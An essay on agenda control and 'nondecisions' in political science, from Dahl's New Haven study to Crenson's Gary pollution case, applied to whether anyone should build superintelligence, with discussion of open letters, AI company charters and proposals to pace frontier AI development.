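# Nondecisions and agenda control over whether to build advanced AI

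## Power, agendas and the question of whether to build

Agenda control is the power to choose which options come up for a decision, or to keep an option from coming up. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1960s, during a long debate over who ran American cities. They had noticed that a group can get its way by winning a dispute or by keeping it from arising, and that a dispute that never arises leaves researchers very little to observe. The idea also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because a country may debate at length how to develop AI without ever deciding whether anyone should develop superintelligence at all.

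Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. This is close to the definition in a public statement issued in late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The statement's preamble, reproduced in thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and notes that many leading companies have the stated goal of building it in the coming decade. In 2026 the US government adopted a far wider usage, under which "Super Intelligence" covers all AI. Under that usage, asking whether to build it would have little point, since AI in the wide sense has existed for decades. Frontier AI is a relative term for the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, so some models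 always qualify, whereas superintelligence is a threshold that developers are still working towards.

By December 2026, frontier models working as agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, including research on their successors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. The leaders of these companies and a few rivals make the initial decision about whether to train the next model.

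### The ladder of questions

The first question about superintelligence is whether anyone should develop it. Other questions include how fast to develop it, how safely (with which tests and safeguards, and how much proof of control), who should do it (private companies, a single government or an international body) and for whose benefit. These all assume that the answer to the first question is yes. Suppose a county holds hearings on a new motorway and invites views on the route, the noise barriers, the contractor and the tolls. The hearings may be honest and well attended, and residents may win real concessions, but the hearings give them no chance to reject the motorway itself.

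The rungs are less separate than the picture suggests. A safety requirement that no developer can meet amounts to a refusal to build, and so does a slow enough timetable. The 2025 statement spans several rungs. Its signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. A reader who expects both conditions to be met within a few years will see this mostly as a position on pace and safety, while one who expects neither will see a permanent ban. The statement still answers the question of whether to build, because not building is among the options and the prohibition stays in force until someone makes the case for lifting it. A bill on safety audits, by contrast, can pass or fail without addressing that option.

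The lower rungs still matter, and work on them need not be evasive. A legislator who thinks that rival countries will build superintelligence regardless has a respectable reason to spend her time on safety rules, and one who expects enormous benefits has a reason to work on how to share them. Silence about whether to build can reflect a considered judgement, but it can also have less creditable causes. The debate over who holds power in cities produced the vocabulary for distinguishing these cases.

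### Who governed New Haven

In 1953 the sociologist Floyd Hunter reported that a small number of corporate leaders held power in Atlanta. Three years later C. Wright Mills made a similar claim about the whole United States, with generals and political insiders alongside the corporate rich. Hunter had identified his leaders by asking professionals, and the supposedly powerful themselves, whom they considered most powerful. Political scientists scorned this method because they thought it recorded reputations. The sociologist Domhoff recounts the dispute in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*. He sides with Hunter and Mills but fairly reports the critics' central complaint that neither man had examined a range of specific decisions to see who got their way.

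Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, set out to do that in New Haven, the city around his university. *Who Governs?* (1961) opens with the question of who governs a democracy in which nearly every adult may vote but people differ greatly in wealth, knowledge, social position and access to officials. New Haven had fair elections, but in 1957 fifty property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 of its taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of all its real property. Dahl wanted to know whether they ran the city.

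Dahl looked at three kinds of decision: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. As the political theorist Steven Lukes describes the procedure in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Dahl established for each decision who had initiated the proposal that won, who had vetoed somebody else's, and whose proposals had failed. He then counted successes and defeats, and took the people with the highest proportion of successes to be the most influential. He was relying on a simple notion of power: one person has power over another to the extent that the first gets the second to do what he or she would not have done anyway.

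By this measure no single group dominated, and different people prevailed in different areas. Few citizens had much direct influence on any decision, but most had some indirect influence, because elected leaders kept voters' likely reactions in mind. Resources were still unequal, but people who had a lot of one resource no longer had a lot of them all, as the city's old patrician families had. "An elite no longer rules New Haven," Dahl concluded. He rejected the possibility that businessmen governed in secret, partly because none of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed had hinted at this.

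Dahl measured the first face of power, which is prevailing in an open dispute over a decision. In a mill town, the mill's owners show this power when the council votes on a smoke ordinance and their side wins. The great merit of the approach is that it can prove its user wrong. It also does not always show power to be widely spread. Lukes, who thinks it inadequate, grants that it yields elitist conclusions where an elite dominates the decisions, and Domhoff cites later studies of Atlanta that traced decisions as Dahl did and supported Hunter's conclusions. Domhoff also disputes the New Haven result, based on interviews and archives he worked through in later decades. But a different objection, which would hold even if Dahl had scored every decision correctly, proved more important for political theory.

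### Conflicts that never start

E. E. Schattschneider had supplied the premise a year before Dahl's book appeared. All political organisation, he wrote, favours airing some kinds of conflict and suppressing others: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." He called this the mobilization of bias, meaning the values, rules and procedures of a political system that favour some issues and groups over others. For example, a school board that meets on weekday afternoons will hear little from parents with jobs, even if every member wants to hear from them.

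In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used the premise to criticize Dahl. They thought that Hunter's school had missed both faces of power and that Dahl's had seen only one. The second face is confining decisions to issues that do not threaten the powerful. In the mill town, no councillors propose a smoke ordinance, because they can all guess how the mill would react. A researcher who counts the council's votes will find no defeated clean-air proposals and may conclude that the mill has no particular influence over the issue.

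Their best evidence came from Dahl's own account. A citizens' commission in New Haven had neither initiated nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this to show that it had almost no power. But Dahl had also remarked on the mayor's skill in estimating what the commission would support or reject. As *Two Faces of Power* points out, the record would look the same if the commission had been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it might dislike. Political scientists use the term "anticipated reaction" for holding back or softening a demand because one expects rejection or punishment. The commission's record is therefore consistent with both great power and almost none, and counting decisions cannot show which it had.

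The smoking mill town has a real counterpart, which Lukes takes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in American cities. East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, had equally dirty air and similar populations. East Chicago acted on its pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary had been built by just one, US Steel, and owed its prosperity to it. Gary also had a strong party organisation. On Crenson's account, US Steel hardly had to act. One campaigner remembered executives who would nod, agree that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way, and he wished there had been a fight. For years the company's reputation was enough to keep the issue from being raised.

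The comparison with East Chicago makes the case persuasive. Without it, Gary's long silence might mean only that people in a steel town cared more about wages than about clean air. Lukes concedes that the argument still assumes cleaner air would not have cost people their jobs. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, named such silences "nondecisions". A nondecision occurs when prevailing values, rules or power relations stop a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision.

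In 1974, Lukes added a third dimension of power, which is averting conflict by shaping what people perceive, believe and want, so that no grievance forms. In this case, the mill town's residents have breathed the smoke since childhood and, if they think of it at all, see it as a kind of weather. Dahl had partly recognized this, writing that leaders "also shape preferences", but his scoring method didn't measure it. The word "dimension" has stuck, but a later critical essay, *Lukes on power*, objects that it wrongly suggests quantities that can each vary independently, when the forms of power Lukes describes are more like tools in a kit. The essay adds that Lukes offers little on the social mechanisms that give some people these tools and not others.

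 The three forms overlap in practice, and one company may rely on all of them at once.

### A charge to test

Each form has a possible counterpart in the politics of superintelligence. Companies might lobby against a bill to prohibit superintelligence and defeat it in a vote. Legislators might instead never draft such a bill, for fear of losing donors or being ridiculed. Or citizens might come to see superintelligence as inevitable and form no view on whether they want it. Evidence of one form doesn't establish the others. A voting record can show that a bill was defeated, but not that legislators avoided drafting one.

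The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* accuses technology companies of pursuing potentially dangerous technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent". A stronger charge would be that people who gain from building superintelligence, or the institutions they work through, have kept the question of whether to build it from being decided. Consent may be missing without any such suppression, perhaps because nobody with authority has thought to ask for it or because most people have had more pressing concerns. The stronger charge doesn't require a plot, either. Bachrach and Baratz allowed that those who dominate may be unaware of their dominance because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position.

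Dahl's allies raised objections that apply here. Nelson Polsby argued that for every event there is an infinity of things that did not happen, and an outsider who picks out the significant ones is likely to prejudice the result. Raymond Wolfinger complained that the supply of possible nondecisions could suit any ideology. Lukes rightly replies that power may be at work in a given case even if it is hard to show. That difficulty is still no reason to presume that it is.

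Polsby accepted one kind of non-event as significant, an outcome that a good number of people in the community wanted and did not get. A prohibition on superintelligence seems to qualify, since the demand for it comes from the people who signed the statement and not from an outside observer. The statement has 71,390 signatures by the Future of Life Institute's count, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists among the signatories five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and public figures of left and right.

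However, the same list also counts against the charge of suppression, because people of that standing can usually get a hearing. Polsby thought that when people openly pursue a goal, the ordinary study of decisions has a reasonable chance of showing what happens to it. Supporters of a prohibition may have made their case in public and persuaded too few people. Bachrach and Baratz would answer that a demand can attract wide publicity and still die before any body with authority takes it up. Choosing between these accounts requires knowing who could have put a prohibition to a vote, whether they wanted to, and what they expected to happen if they tried. The charge fails if lawmakers weighed the option and rejected it on its merits, or if few citizens want it once they understand it.

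## What a nondecision is and how one can be shown

A city council may never discuss smoke because it is afraid of the mill, or because it has heard no complaints. Bachrach and Baratz needed a definition that would separate such cases. Their definition, near the end of their 1963 article, lists four obstacles that can stop a grievance: a community's dominant values, its accepted rules of the game, the existing power relations among its groups, and the instruments of force. One may be enough, or several may work together.

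In the mill town, residents may think it disloyal to complain about the mill that supports them (a value). The council may hear only proposals that a sitting member sponsors (a rule). The shopkeepers who cough the most may depend on the mill for business (a power relation). The police may break up a protest meeting (force). In each case, somebody has a grievance that the council never has to accept or reject.

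A council that hears the case for a smoke ordinance and then shelves it has made a decision. Bachrach and Baratz define a decision as a choice among alternative modes of action, which covers choosing not to act or to put the matter off. A nondecision needs no such choice, because the mobilization of bias is enough to keep the matter from coming up. When a council shelves a proposal, there are usually minutes that voters can use to hold the members accountable, but nobody has to answer for a proposal that no member made.

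A nondecision is a nonevent, so nobody can observe it. Bachrach and Baratz accept this, but argue that a researcher can observe the grievance and the values, rules and power relations that stand in its way. Researchers can study the process by which these affect the grievance, even though the result is invisible. Similarly, a road planner who cannot count the cyclists who stay at home can still ask people whether they would like to cycle, and look at the road.

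People also keep quiet for different reasons, and most of the 1963 article is about telling such reasons apart. Bachrach and Baratz use "power" only for compliance obtained by threatening severe sanctions. They call it influence when there is no threat, authority when a person finds the demand reasonable by his own values, and manipulation when he doesn't notice the demand. Their example is a Southern town that obeys a court order to desegregate. Officials fear contempt charges, moderates accept the ruling or at least the court's right to make it, others follow neighbours they respect, and many just conform. A hundred legislators who never mention a ban on superintelligence could have equally mixed reasons, and only those who are afraid of such sanctions would be responding to power in this sense.

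The article is less consistent about whether anyone has to do the suppressing. Its opening pages describe nondecision-making as a practice of limiting decisions to safe issues "by manipulating" values, myths and institutions, which implies a manipulator, but the definition at the end doesn't require one. Much of the later criticism concerned this inconsistency.

### The schoolmen of Springdale

Bachrach and Baratz took their main illustration from *Small Town in Mass Society* (1958), Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had basic grievances but prudently kept them to themselves, because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town traditionally settled its business by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like them.

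Bachrach and Baratz concede that the schoolmen had made a decision, but nobody else had decided anything about their grievances. The schoolmen were responding to what they knew of the town's leaders, who could and often did, perhaps without quite realizing it, use authority, power and influence against people in the schoolmen's position. This is an anticipated reaction, an idea Bachrach and Baratz borrowed from the political scientist Carl Friedrich.

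Power is hard to infer from outcomes when people act on the reactions they expect from others. A president who sends Congress only the bills he expects a majority to like will see them all enacted, but this does not show that he has power over Congress. People can also misjudge those reactions. In a footnote, Bachrach and Baratz describe a person who grudgingly conforms to what he thinks another wants, and later finds that he misread the other's wishes or that he would not have been punished. The schoolmen's silence is good evidence of what they expected, but much weaker evidence of what Springdale's leaders would have done. Likewise, a senator may drop a proposal for fear of donors who would not have minded it.

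Bachrach and Baratz argue that this doesn't require mind-reading, because a patient observer can infer intent from behaviour, as courts do every day. They admit that their approach is less workable than Dahl's.

Bachrach and Baratz also predicted that when people push a submerged issue into the open, as black Americans in the South were then doing, defenders of the existing order will turn the mobilization of bias "directly and consciously" against those who demand redress. Rules that had worked by habit then need somebody to invoke them. This puts the rules at risk, presumably because people who have watched an official use a rule against them can start to ask whom it benefits.

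Researchers can check this prediction by looking at how people respond when an issue emerges. If bias had been keeping it off the agenda, its emergence should provoke procedural obstruction and attacks on the standing of those who raised it. If there had just been little interest, the response should be indifference or ordinary argument. The check is rough, since people in ordinary disputes also use any rule that helps them. Researchers can apply it to superintelligence because supporters of a prohibition have already made their demand in public.

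### The charge of a hidden elite

Many believed that Dahl's school had already won its argument with Hunter's elitist school. Merelman (1968), in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, thought that Bachrach, Baratz and their allies, whom he called "neo-elitists", were trying to restore "the elitist Humpty Dumpty" with a stronger theory.

Merelman had two main complaints. The first concerned "false consensus", the idea that an elite can manufacture the agreement that seems to support it. He invoked the philosopher Karl Popper's criterion that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. If open conflict and quiet agreement both count as evidence of an elite, no observation could count against the elite's existence. His second complaint was that the neo-elitists greatly overestimated leaders' freedom. Research on leadership showed how tightly groups bind their leaders to shared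 values, and even Springdale's small, homogeneous elite could not maintain a steady consensus. Merelman also doubted that political activists, who tend to have strong convictions and want to use politics to achieve something, would tolerate perpetual nondecisions.

This is a strong objection to anyone who assumes a standing elite and then attributes every silence to it. It is a weaker objection to the definition at the end of the 1963 article, which doesn't require an elite. In their 1970 book, *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz wrote that elitism is "neither foreordained nor omnipresent" and that the mobilization of bias can benefit a clear majority, as opponents of the Vietnam War could attest. Someone who alleges a nondecision about superintelligence might therefore find that most citizens support the bias.

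### The definition of 1970

Other critics kept objecting that when someone does nothing because he anticipates trouble, that is a nonevent, and there is nothing to verify. *Power and Poverty*, which reports field research on anti-poverty politics in Baltimore, responded with a new definition, which Lukes quotes. It defines a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or frustrates an open or hidden challenge to the values or interests of the person making it. The book also describes how demands are defeated at different stages. Opponents may suppress a demand before anyone voices it, keep it covert, block it before it reaches the body that could decide on it, or, if all that fails, weaken it when officials carry out the decision.

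The change made nondecisions observable, because decisions leave evidence. But it also extended the term to acts that the 1963 article had excluded. If a mayor vetoes a smoke ordinance after a year of public argument, the veto is only a decision under the 1963 definition. Under the 1970 wording it is also a nondecision, since the mayor has thwarted a manifest challenge. According to the book, the dominant group may also make nondecisions without being aware of any challenger, just by supporting the established political process. Lukes remarks that an unconscious decision looks like a contradiction in terms.

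The book is more useful on grievances. An overt grievance has already produced an issue within the political system. A covert one is still outside that system, but an investigator can find it, for example in what people tell her privately. If she finds neither kind, she must presume that people agree with the way things are, in which case nondecision-making is impossible. Bachrach and Baratz admitted that they could not tell whether universal acquiescence was genuine or enforced, and suggested that this was perhaps a problem for a philosopher.

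Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, pointed out that the new wording seemed to mean that a decision-maker commits a nondecision "every time he wins". He found that the book's Baltimore chapters counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They also counted the warm support that the city's most important business association gave to racial integration, because it helped to keep middle-class and militant black residents apart. A concept that covers all of these excludes very little. There is no good defence of the 1970 definition on this point, and the sensible course is to return to the 1963 definition, which separates open defeats from nondecisions.

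### Whether anyone can get the evidence

Wolfinger's other objection, which applies to both definitions, was that the necessary data are hard or impossible to gather, and that the data one can gather support no sensible conclusion about who has power. He could cite *Power and Poverty*, which warns that questioning the people concerned will be of little use because they may be unaware of what happened, anxious to hide it, or preoccupied with their defeat. Bachrach and Baratz had also commissioned a sample survey of Baltimore residents and then scarcely used it. Wolfinger added that scholars were already studying the components of the idea, such as how different forms of city government affect policy, without needing the word "nondecision".

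Wolfinger was too pessimistic about the data, as some of his own examples show. The record of New Haven's citizens' commission had left its power in doubt, but he cites evidence that by the early 1960s people in the city had come to see it as under the mayor's control. A tally of votes leaves out that kind of information, which clearly suggests that the commission was weak.

Anticipated reactions are common throughout politics, and other examples show that they restrain prominent people too. In Seattle, most of the businessmen whom one researcher had identified as the city's most influential people favoured a right-to-work law (a law against compulsory union membership) but were afraid to say so publicly, and the measure failed. In Springdale itself, a group called the Community Club could get the village board to act by gathering enough support for a proposal, because the board's members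 wanted to avoid a rival slate of candidates. Wolfinger also refers to the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a person may rationally stay out of collective action because her own effort will hardly affect the result. People may therefore have a grievance and do nothing about it even when nobody has frightened them.

The claim that the concept is superfluous is harder to dismiss. A finding that some rule favours incumbents is interesting even without the concept. But it is evidence about a suppressed issue only if a researcher connects the rule to a particular grievance and asks whether the rule kept that grievance off the agenda. General studies of city government do not usually do this.

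A few years later, Debnam (1975) made a different objection in *Nondecisions and Power*, that the concept lumps together covert control and the general mobilization of bias. The mill's manager exercises covert control if he takes a councillor aside and warns him off. If the council meets when mill hands are on shift, the bias of the timetable may have the same effect even though nobody planned it. General bias can even work against the people who make the decisions, which the 1970 definition rules out. Debnam thought that the ordinary analysis of decisions could handle whatever was worth keeping in the concept.

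Bachrach and Baratz (1975), in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, replied to Debnam with some exasperation. They wrote that in a reasonably stable political system, people who shape or reinforce the underlying norms, precedents, myths, institutions and procedures exercise most of the power, rather than those who make decisions or set agendas. In their view, students of decisions miss this power because they take all these things as given. They added in a note that Debnam contradicted himself by claiming that ordinary decision analysis could observe these acts while also calling them unobservable nonevents.

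That is a fair reply to the claim that studying decisions is enough. But it does not address the confusion Debnam identified, because it gives no way to tell a procedure that somebody maintains to keep a challenge out from one that keeps it out by accident. The two need different evidence and support different accusations. *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* does concede that its authors' idea of interest may have been too narrow to analyse a community where nobody dissents. It credits Lukes for this point and calls Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution "first-rate".

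### Thirteen years in Gary

Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* came out in 1971, the same year as Wolfinger's article, and is still the best answer to it. Crenson asked why many American cities had failed to make an issue of dirty air. According to Lukes's account, he first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could explain the differences by itself. He then compared East Chicago, which passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949, with Gary, which waited until 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary, but Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked in 1949.

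U.S. Steel's reputation eventually stopped keeping campaigners from raising the issue, but they got nowhere for several more years. They finally made progress largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act. Even then, Crenson argued, the company influenced the contents of the 1962 ordinance without taking any action on it. He thought this contradicted the pluralist rule that political power belongs to political actors.

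Two cities are weak evidence, so Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution was less likely to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power or kept silent about it. Strong parties generally hurt the issue, because clean air benefits everyone and party machines prefer favours they can give to particular people. But where industry had a high reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, since the party would use it to bargain for industrial influence. Gary does not fit this last finding well. It had a dominant company and a strong party, so the party should have helped the issue, and U.S. Steel must therefore account for more of what happened there than the simple contrast with East Chicago suggests.

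Crenson also found causes other than fear. The costs of pollution control fall on a few firms, which will resist hard, while its benefits are spread so thinly that few people will fight for them. Issues can also crowd one another out. Leaders concerned with attracting business tended to ignore air pollution.

Debnam admired Crenson's ingenuity but had two criticisms. The first was that if nondecisions happen at the boundary between what is political and what is not, a researcher needs to know exactly where that boundary lies, and Crenson could not say. The second was that the larger sample reduced the cities to little more than "statistical artifacts" and lost the life of each community. This criticism is less damaging, because Crenson also studied two cities in detail, and each approach makes up for some of what the other lacks.

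Jobs are a more serious problem, because the case rests on the assumption that cleaner air would not have eliminated any. *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* (Greer 1974), a study of the same city's failure to deal with water pollution, casts doubt on that assumption. U.S. Steel's mill was emptying more than 600 million gallons a day into the Grand Calumet River and Lake Michigan. Richard Hatcher, who campaigned for mayor in 1967, promised a local ordinance against water pollution and then did nothing about it. Greer reports that officials in city hall tacitly feared any avoidable quarrel with the company, largely because they thought it might leave. He considered this fear reasonable, since managers often took the cost of pollution controls into account when deciding which old mills to close. An official who fears that a mill will become unprofitable is weighing jobs against clean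 water, and it is not obvious that anyone is exercising power over him. It would be different if the company had threatened to leave in order to punish the city.

Greer also gives several innocent reasons for the inaction. Hatcher did not control the Board of Health for his first three years, and he lacked a council majority throughout his first term. His aides gave water pollution a low priority, knew little about what was happening to the river, and felt little public pressure. Most of the pollution went elsewhere, reaching Chicago's water system a few days later, while Gary drew its water from three miles out in the lake. The same administration also made serious efforts to control air pollution from the same mill. If fear of U.S. Steel had been enough to keep the city from acting on water pollution, it should have prevented those efforts too.

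In June 1971 Gary's new health commissioner, Herschel Bornstein, entered the mill with a search warrant and took samples from the river, which no city official had ever done. The mill's superintendent called it a "raid" and accused him of trying to create an incident. The state pollution board had already refused to test samples for him, saying it tested only drinking water. Neither state nor federal authorities responded to his results, and he later resigned, partly because he felt city hall had not supported him. This is roughly what Bachrach and Baratz predicted in 1963. But the board may have just been applying a routine rule, and Greer's account doesn't settle whether it was.

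### A test in four parts

None of these writers proposed a single test for a nondecision. The following one is a synthesis of their arguments and appears in none of their works. A claim that some question has been the subject of a nondecision is well supported when:

1. identifiable people hold the grievance;
2. a body able to decide on it did not take it up;
3. a traceable mechanism explains why it did not;
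4. a comparison shows that things could have gone otherwise.

Requiring a grievance meets Polsby's objection that outsiders choose their favourite nonevents. The grievance may be covert, as long as surveys, letters or private conversations reveal it. Requiring a deciding body excludes open defeats such as the mayor's veto. A body has taken up a question if it has considered it on its merits, so a reasoned refusal to act counts as a decision.

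The requirement to show a mechanism and a comparison comes from Lukes, who holds that anyone alleging an exercise of power must show what people would otherwise have done and how somebody prevented it. The evidence for the mechanism has to be independent of the silence it is meant to explain. To address Debnam's criticism, it should also establish whether anyone was operating the mechanism or it was a by-product of rules that exist for other reasons. The comparison may be with another city, another period, or another issue before the same body.

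Comparisons can mislead when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Lukes discusses a case in which two people both act on a third, and either alone would have changed his behaviour. Removing one of them makes no difference, although both exercised power. If legislators avoid a subject because of donors, but would also have avoided it because of an unfriendly press, then legislators in a country with the same press and no such donors will avoid it too. A researcher would then have to find a case in which both were absent.

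By this standard, Gary's air is a strong case, with the reservation about jobs, and its water is a weak one. In Springdale the grievance and the mechanism are clear, but there is no comparable town where schoolmen spoke up, so the nondecision is plausible but has not been shown. A claim that falls short of the standard may still be true. The standard also tests only whether something kept the question from a decision, not whether the demand deserved to succeed.

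### Five invented cases

If a legislature debates a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence and defeats it by sixty votes to thirty-eight, it has made a decision. AI companies may have spent heavily to win the vote, and a critic may have good reason to object to how they won, but her objection concerns the first face of power. The defeat would be a nondecision only under the 1970 definition.

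Now suppose that the same bill goes to a committee whose chair never schedules a hearing, and the session ends. The chair has made a choice, possibly a considered one, but the legislature has not. Because its rules let one member keep a bill from the rest, this may be a nondecision. Most bills in most legislatures die without a hearing, so the lack of one is weak evidence by itself. The case is strong if the chair gave time to other bills with no more sponsors and no greater urgency, and his letters show that he wanted to spare colleagues an awkward vote. If he was clearing a backlog and treated this bill like the others, there is only a general bias in favour of whatever is already in the queue.

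An advocate who wants a prohibition might ask the same legislators for safety audits instead. She resembles the schoolmen of Springdale, and her private memos could show both what she wanted and what she feared. But people who bargain routinely ask for what they can get, and she may think audits are a useful first step. She may also have misjudged the legislators. It would help to find a second advocate, with similar views and more secure funding, who asked them for the full prohibition. If they considered his proposal on its merits, then the first advocate's expectation, whatever its source, was keeping the question from them. If they refused to take it seriously, she had judged them correctly, and the researcher would still have to find out why they refused.

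A company's board makes a major decision when it approves a training run for a much more capable model. Showing that there was also a public nondecision requires identifying a particular public body that could have taken up the question. If a regulator had the legal authority to stop the run, and people had asked it to, then the regulator's silence needs explaining. If no public body had that authority, the inquiry should turn to the legislature that could have created such a body. Within the boardroom, directors may have spent four hours on the budget and timetable because the company's founding purpose of building superintelligence made it seem out of order to ask whether to build it at all. That would also be a nondecision, provided that some director or employee wanted to raise the question.

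Finally, the test fails for a public that has never thought about whether anyone should build superintelligence, because nobody holds a grievance. *Power and Poverty* would presume agreement here, which seems too generous, since people who have never considered a question haven't agreed to anything. Lukes would ask whether somebody had shaped what these people notice and want, but saying that somebody had is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

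## Where the question has been raised, narrowed or left out

Each of the invented cases had a single deciding body. In practice, company boards, national legislatures, presidents and prime ministers, international meetings, or voters at a ballot could decide whether anyone builds superintelligence. In any of these settings, the question may never have come up, or the people in charge may have dismissed it, narrowed it to how fast or how safely to build, or decided it. A decision to go ahead counts as much as a decision to stop. A dismissal with good reasons is hard to tell from a decision, so people can agree on what has happened since 2023 and still disagree about what to call it.

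### What the open letters asked for

The question reached the public mainly through open letters, whose signatories had no power to decide it. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked plainly: "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" It said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But it called only for every laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model), and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. No major laboratory paused, and even if they all had, they could have resumed training without anyone answering the question about nonhuman minds.

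The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 reversed this default. Unlike a six-month pause, the prohibition it called for would last until scientists agree and the public consents, so it may never end. Requiring public consent is unusual because it gives citizens a say in whether to build superintelligence, not only in how. But the statement is one sentence long and doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition, who would declare that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would measure "strong public buy-in". A petition can leave these details to legislators, though settling them is most of the work of writing a law. The Future of Life Institute also presented the demand as compatible with AI tools that help "solve our most pressing challenges". The signatories therefore want the agenda to include the option of continuing with AI but stopping short of superintelligence,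 which some replies to them overlook.

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published the third letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories, now 1,171, include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to back work with other countries on technical and political means "to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

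A CNN story that ran on the local station ABC11's site as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated this request. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown, because society "may need the option to buy time". Their statement leaves out the option of not building advanced AI. In a comment beside the statement, one signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the laboratories will soon have AI able to outdo the most gifted humans by nearly any measure of intelligence, which is superintelligence in all but name. Zhao concluded that they should develop it responsibly and thoughtfully.

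Reading the July letter as a softened version of the 2025 statement would require evidence that the signatories wanted more than they asked for. A signatory who expects great benefits from AI and worries about its speed would have asked for exactly what the letter contains. Some of the signatories' colleagues certainly did want more. Two months after the letter, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed an outright ban. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thought the most likely outcome of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These quotations establish a grievance among some people in the companies, but they don't show that the signatories shared it.

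### Company boards and charters

A company's board can decide whether the company will build superintelligence, but its founders have often already decided. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The charter also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. This promise dealt with who should build AGI, on the assumption that someone would.

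Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written more fully than most of his peers about whether to build advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he recalled a "basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He came to think that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that it is possible to build it safely. He adds in brackets that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe differently.

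This is a decision under the 1963 definition. Amodei has considered the alternative, rejected it for stated reasons, and named a belief that would reverse the choice. The sentence about stopping leaves open what evidence would count against that belief and who would judge it. The company would presumably be the judge, and it has a large stake in the answer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a leaked prospectus for the sale of Anthropic's shares that laid out a path to a valuation above two trillion dollars, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who read the warning can decline to buy the shares, but it gives nobody else a decision to make.

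The rest of Amodei's essay is about how to proceed. It outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems with little human involvement), and control of the pace at the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses each principle. Under the legislation, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and governments could block risky training. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

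The blocking power comes closest to addressing whether to build. A government that used it against every attempt at superintelligence would in effect have prohibited superintelligence. But while the 2025 statement would bar everyone from building until its conditions are met, a blocking power requires officials to step in each time, against a company that has already prepared the training run and can say what the delay will cost.

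In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that recursive self-improvement must be pursued very carefully, "if at all", which left open the option of not pursuing that one technique. A few paragraphs later, he assured readers that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Other company leaders have made their answer depend on their rivals. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A board in this position has concluded that it can't pause alone, rather than rejecting a pause outright, and this passes the question to governments. Employees describe the same difficulty in *Pacing the Frontier*, since every company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down by itself.

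Critics of the companies have also tended to move from whether to build advanced AI to narrower questions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied to Amodei's September essay that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, then turned to his main concern, whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. That is a fair objection to letting Amodei set the pace, and it applies at least as strongly to letting him decide whether to build advanced AI at all.

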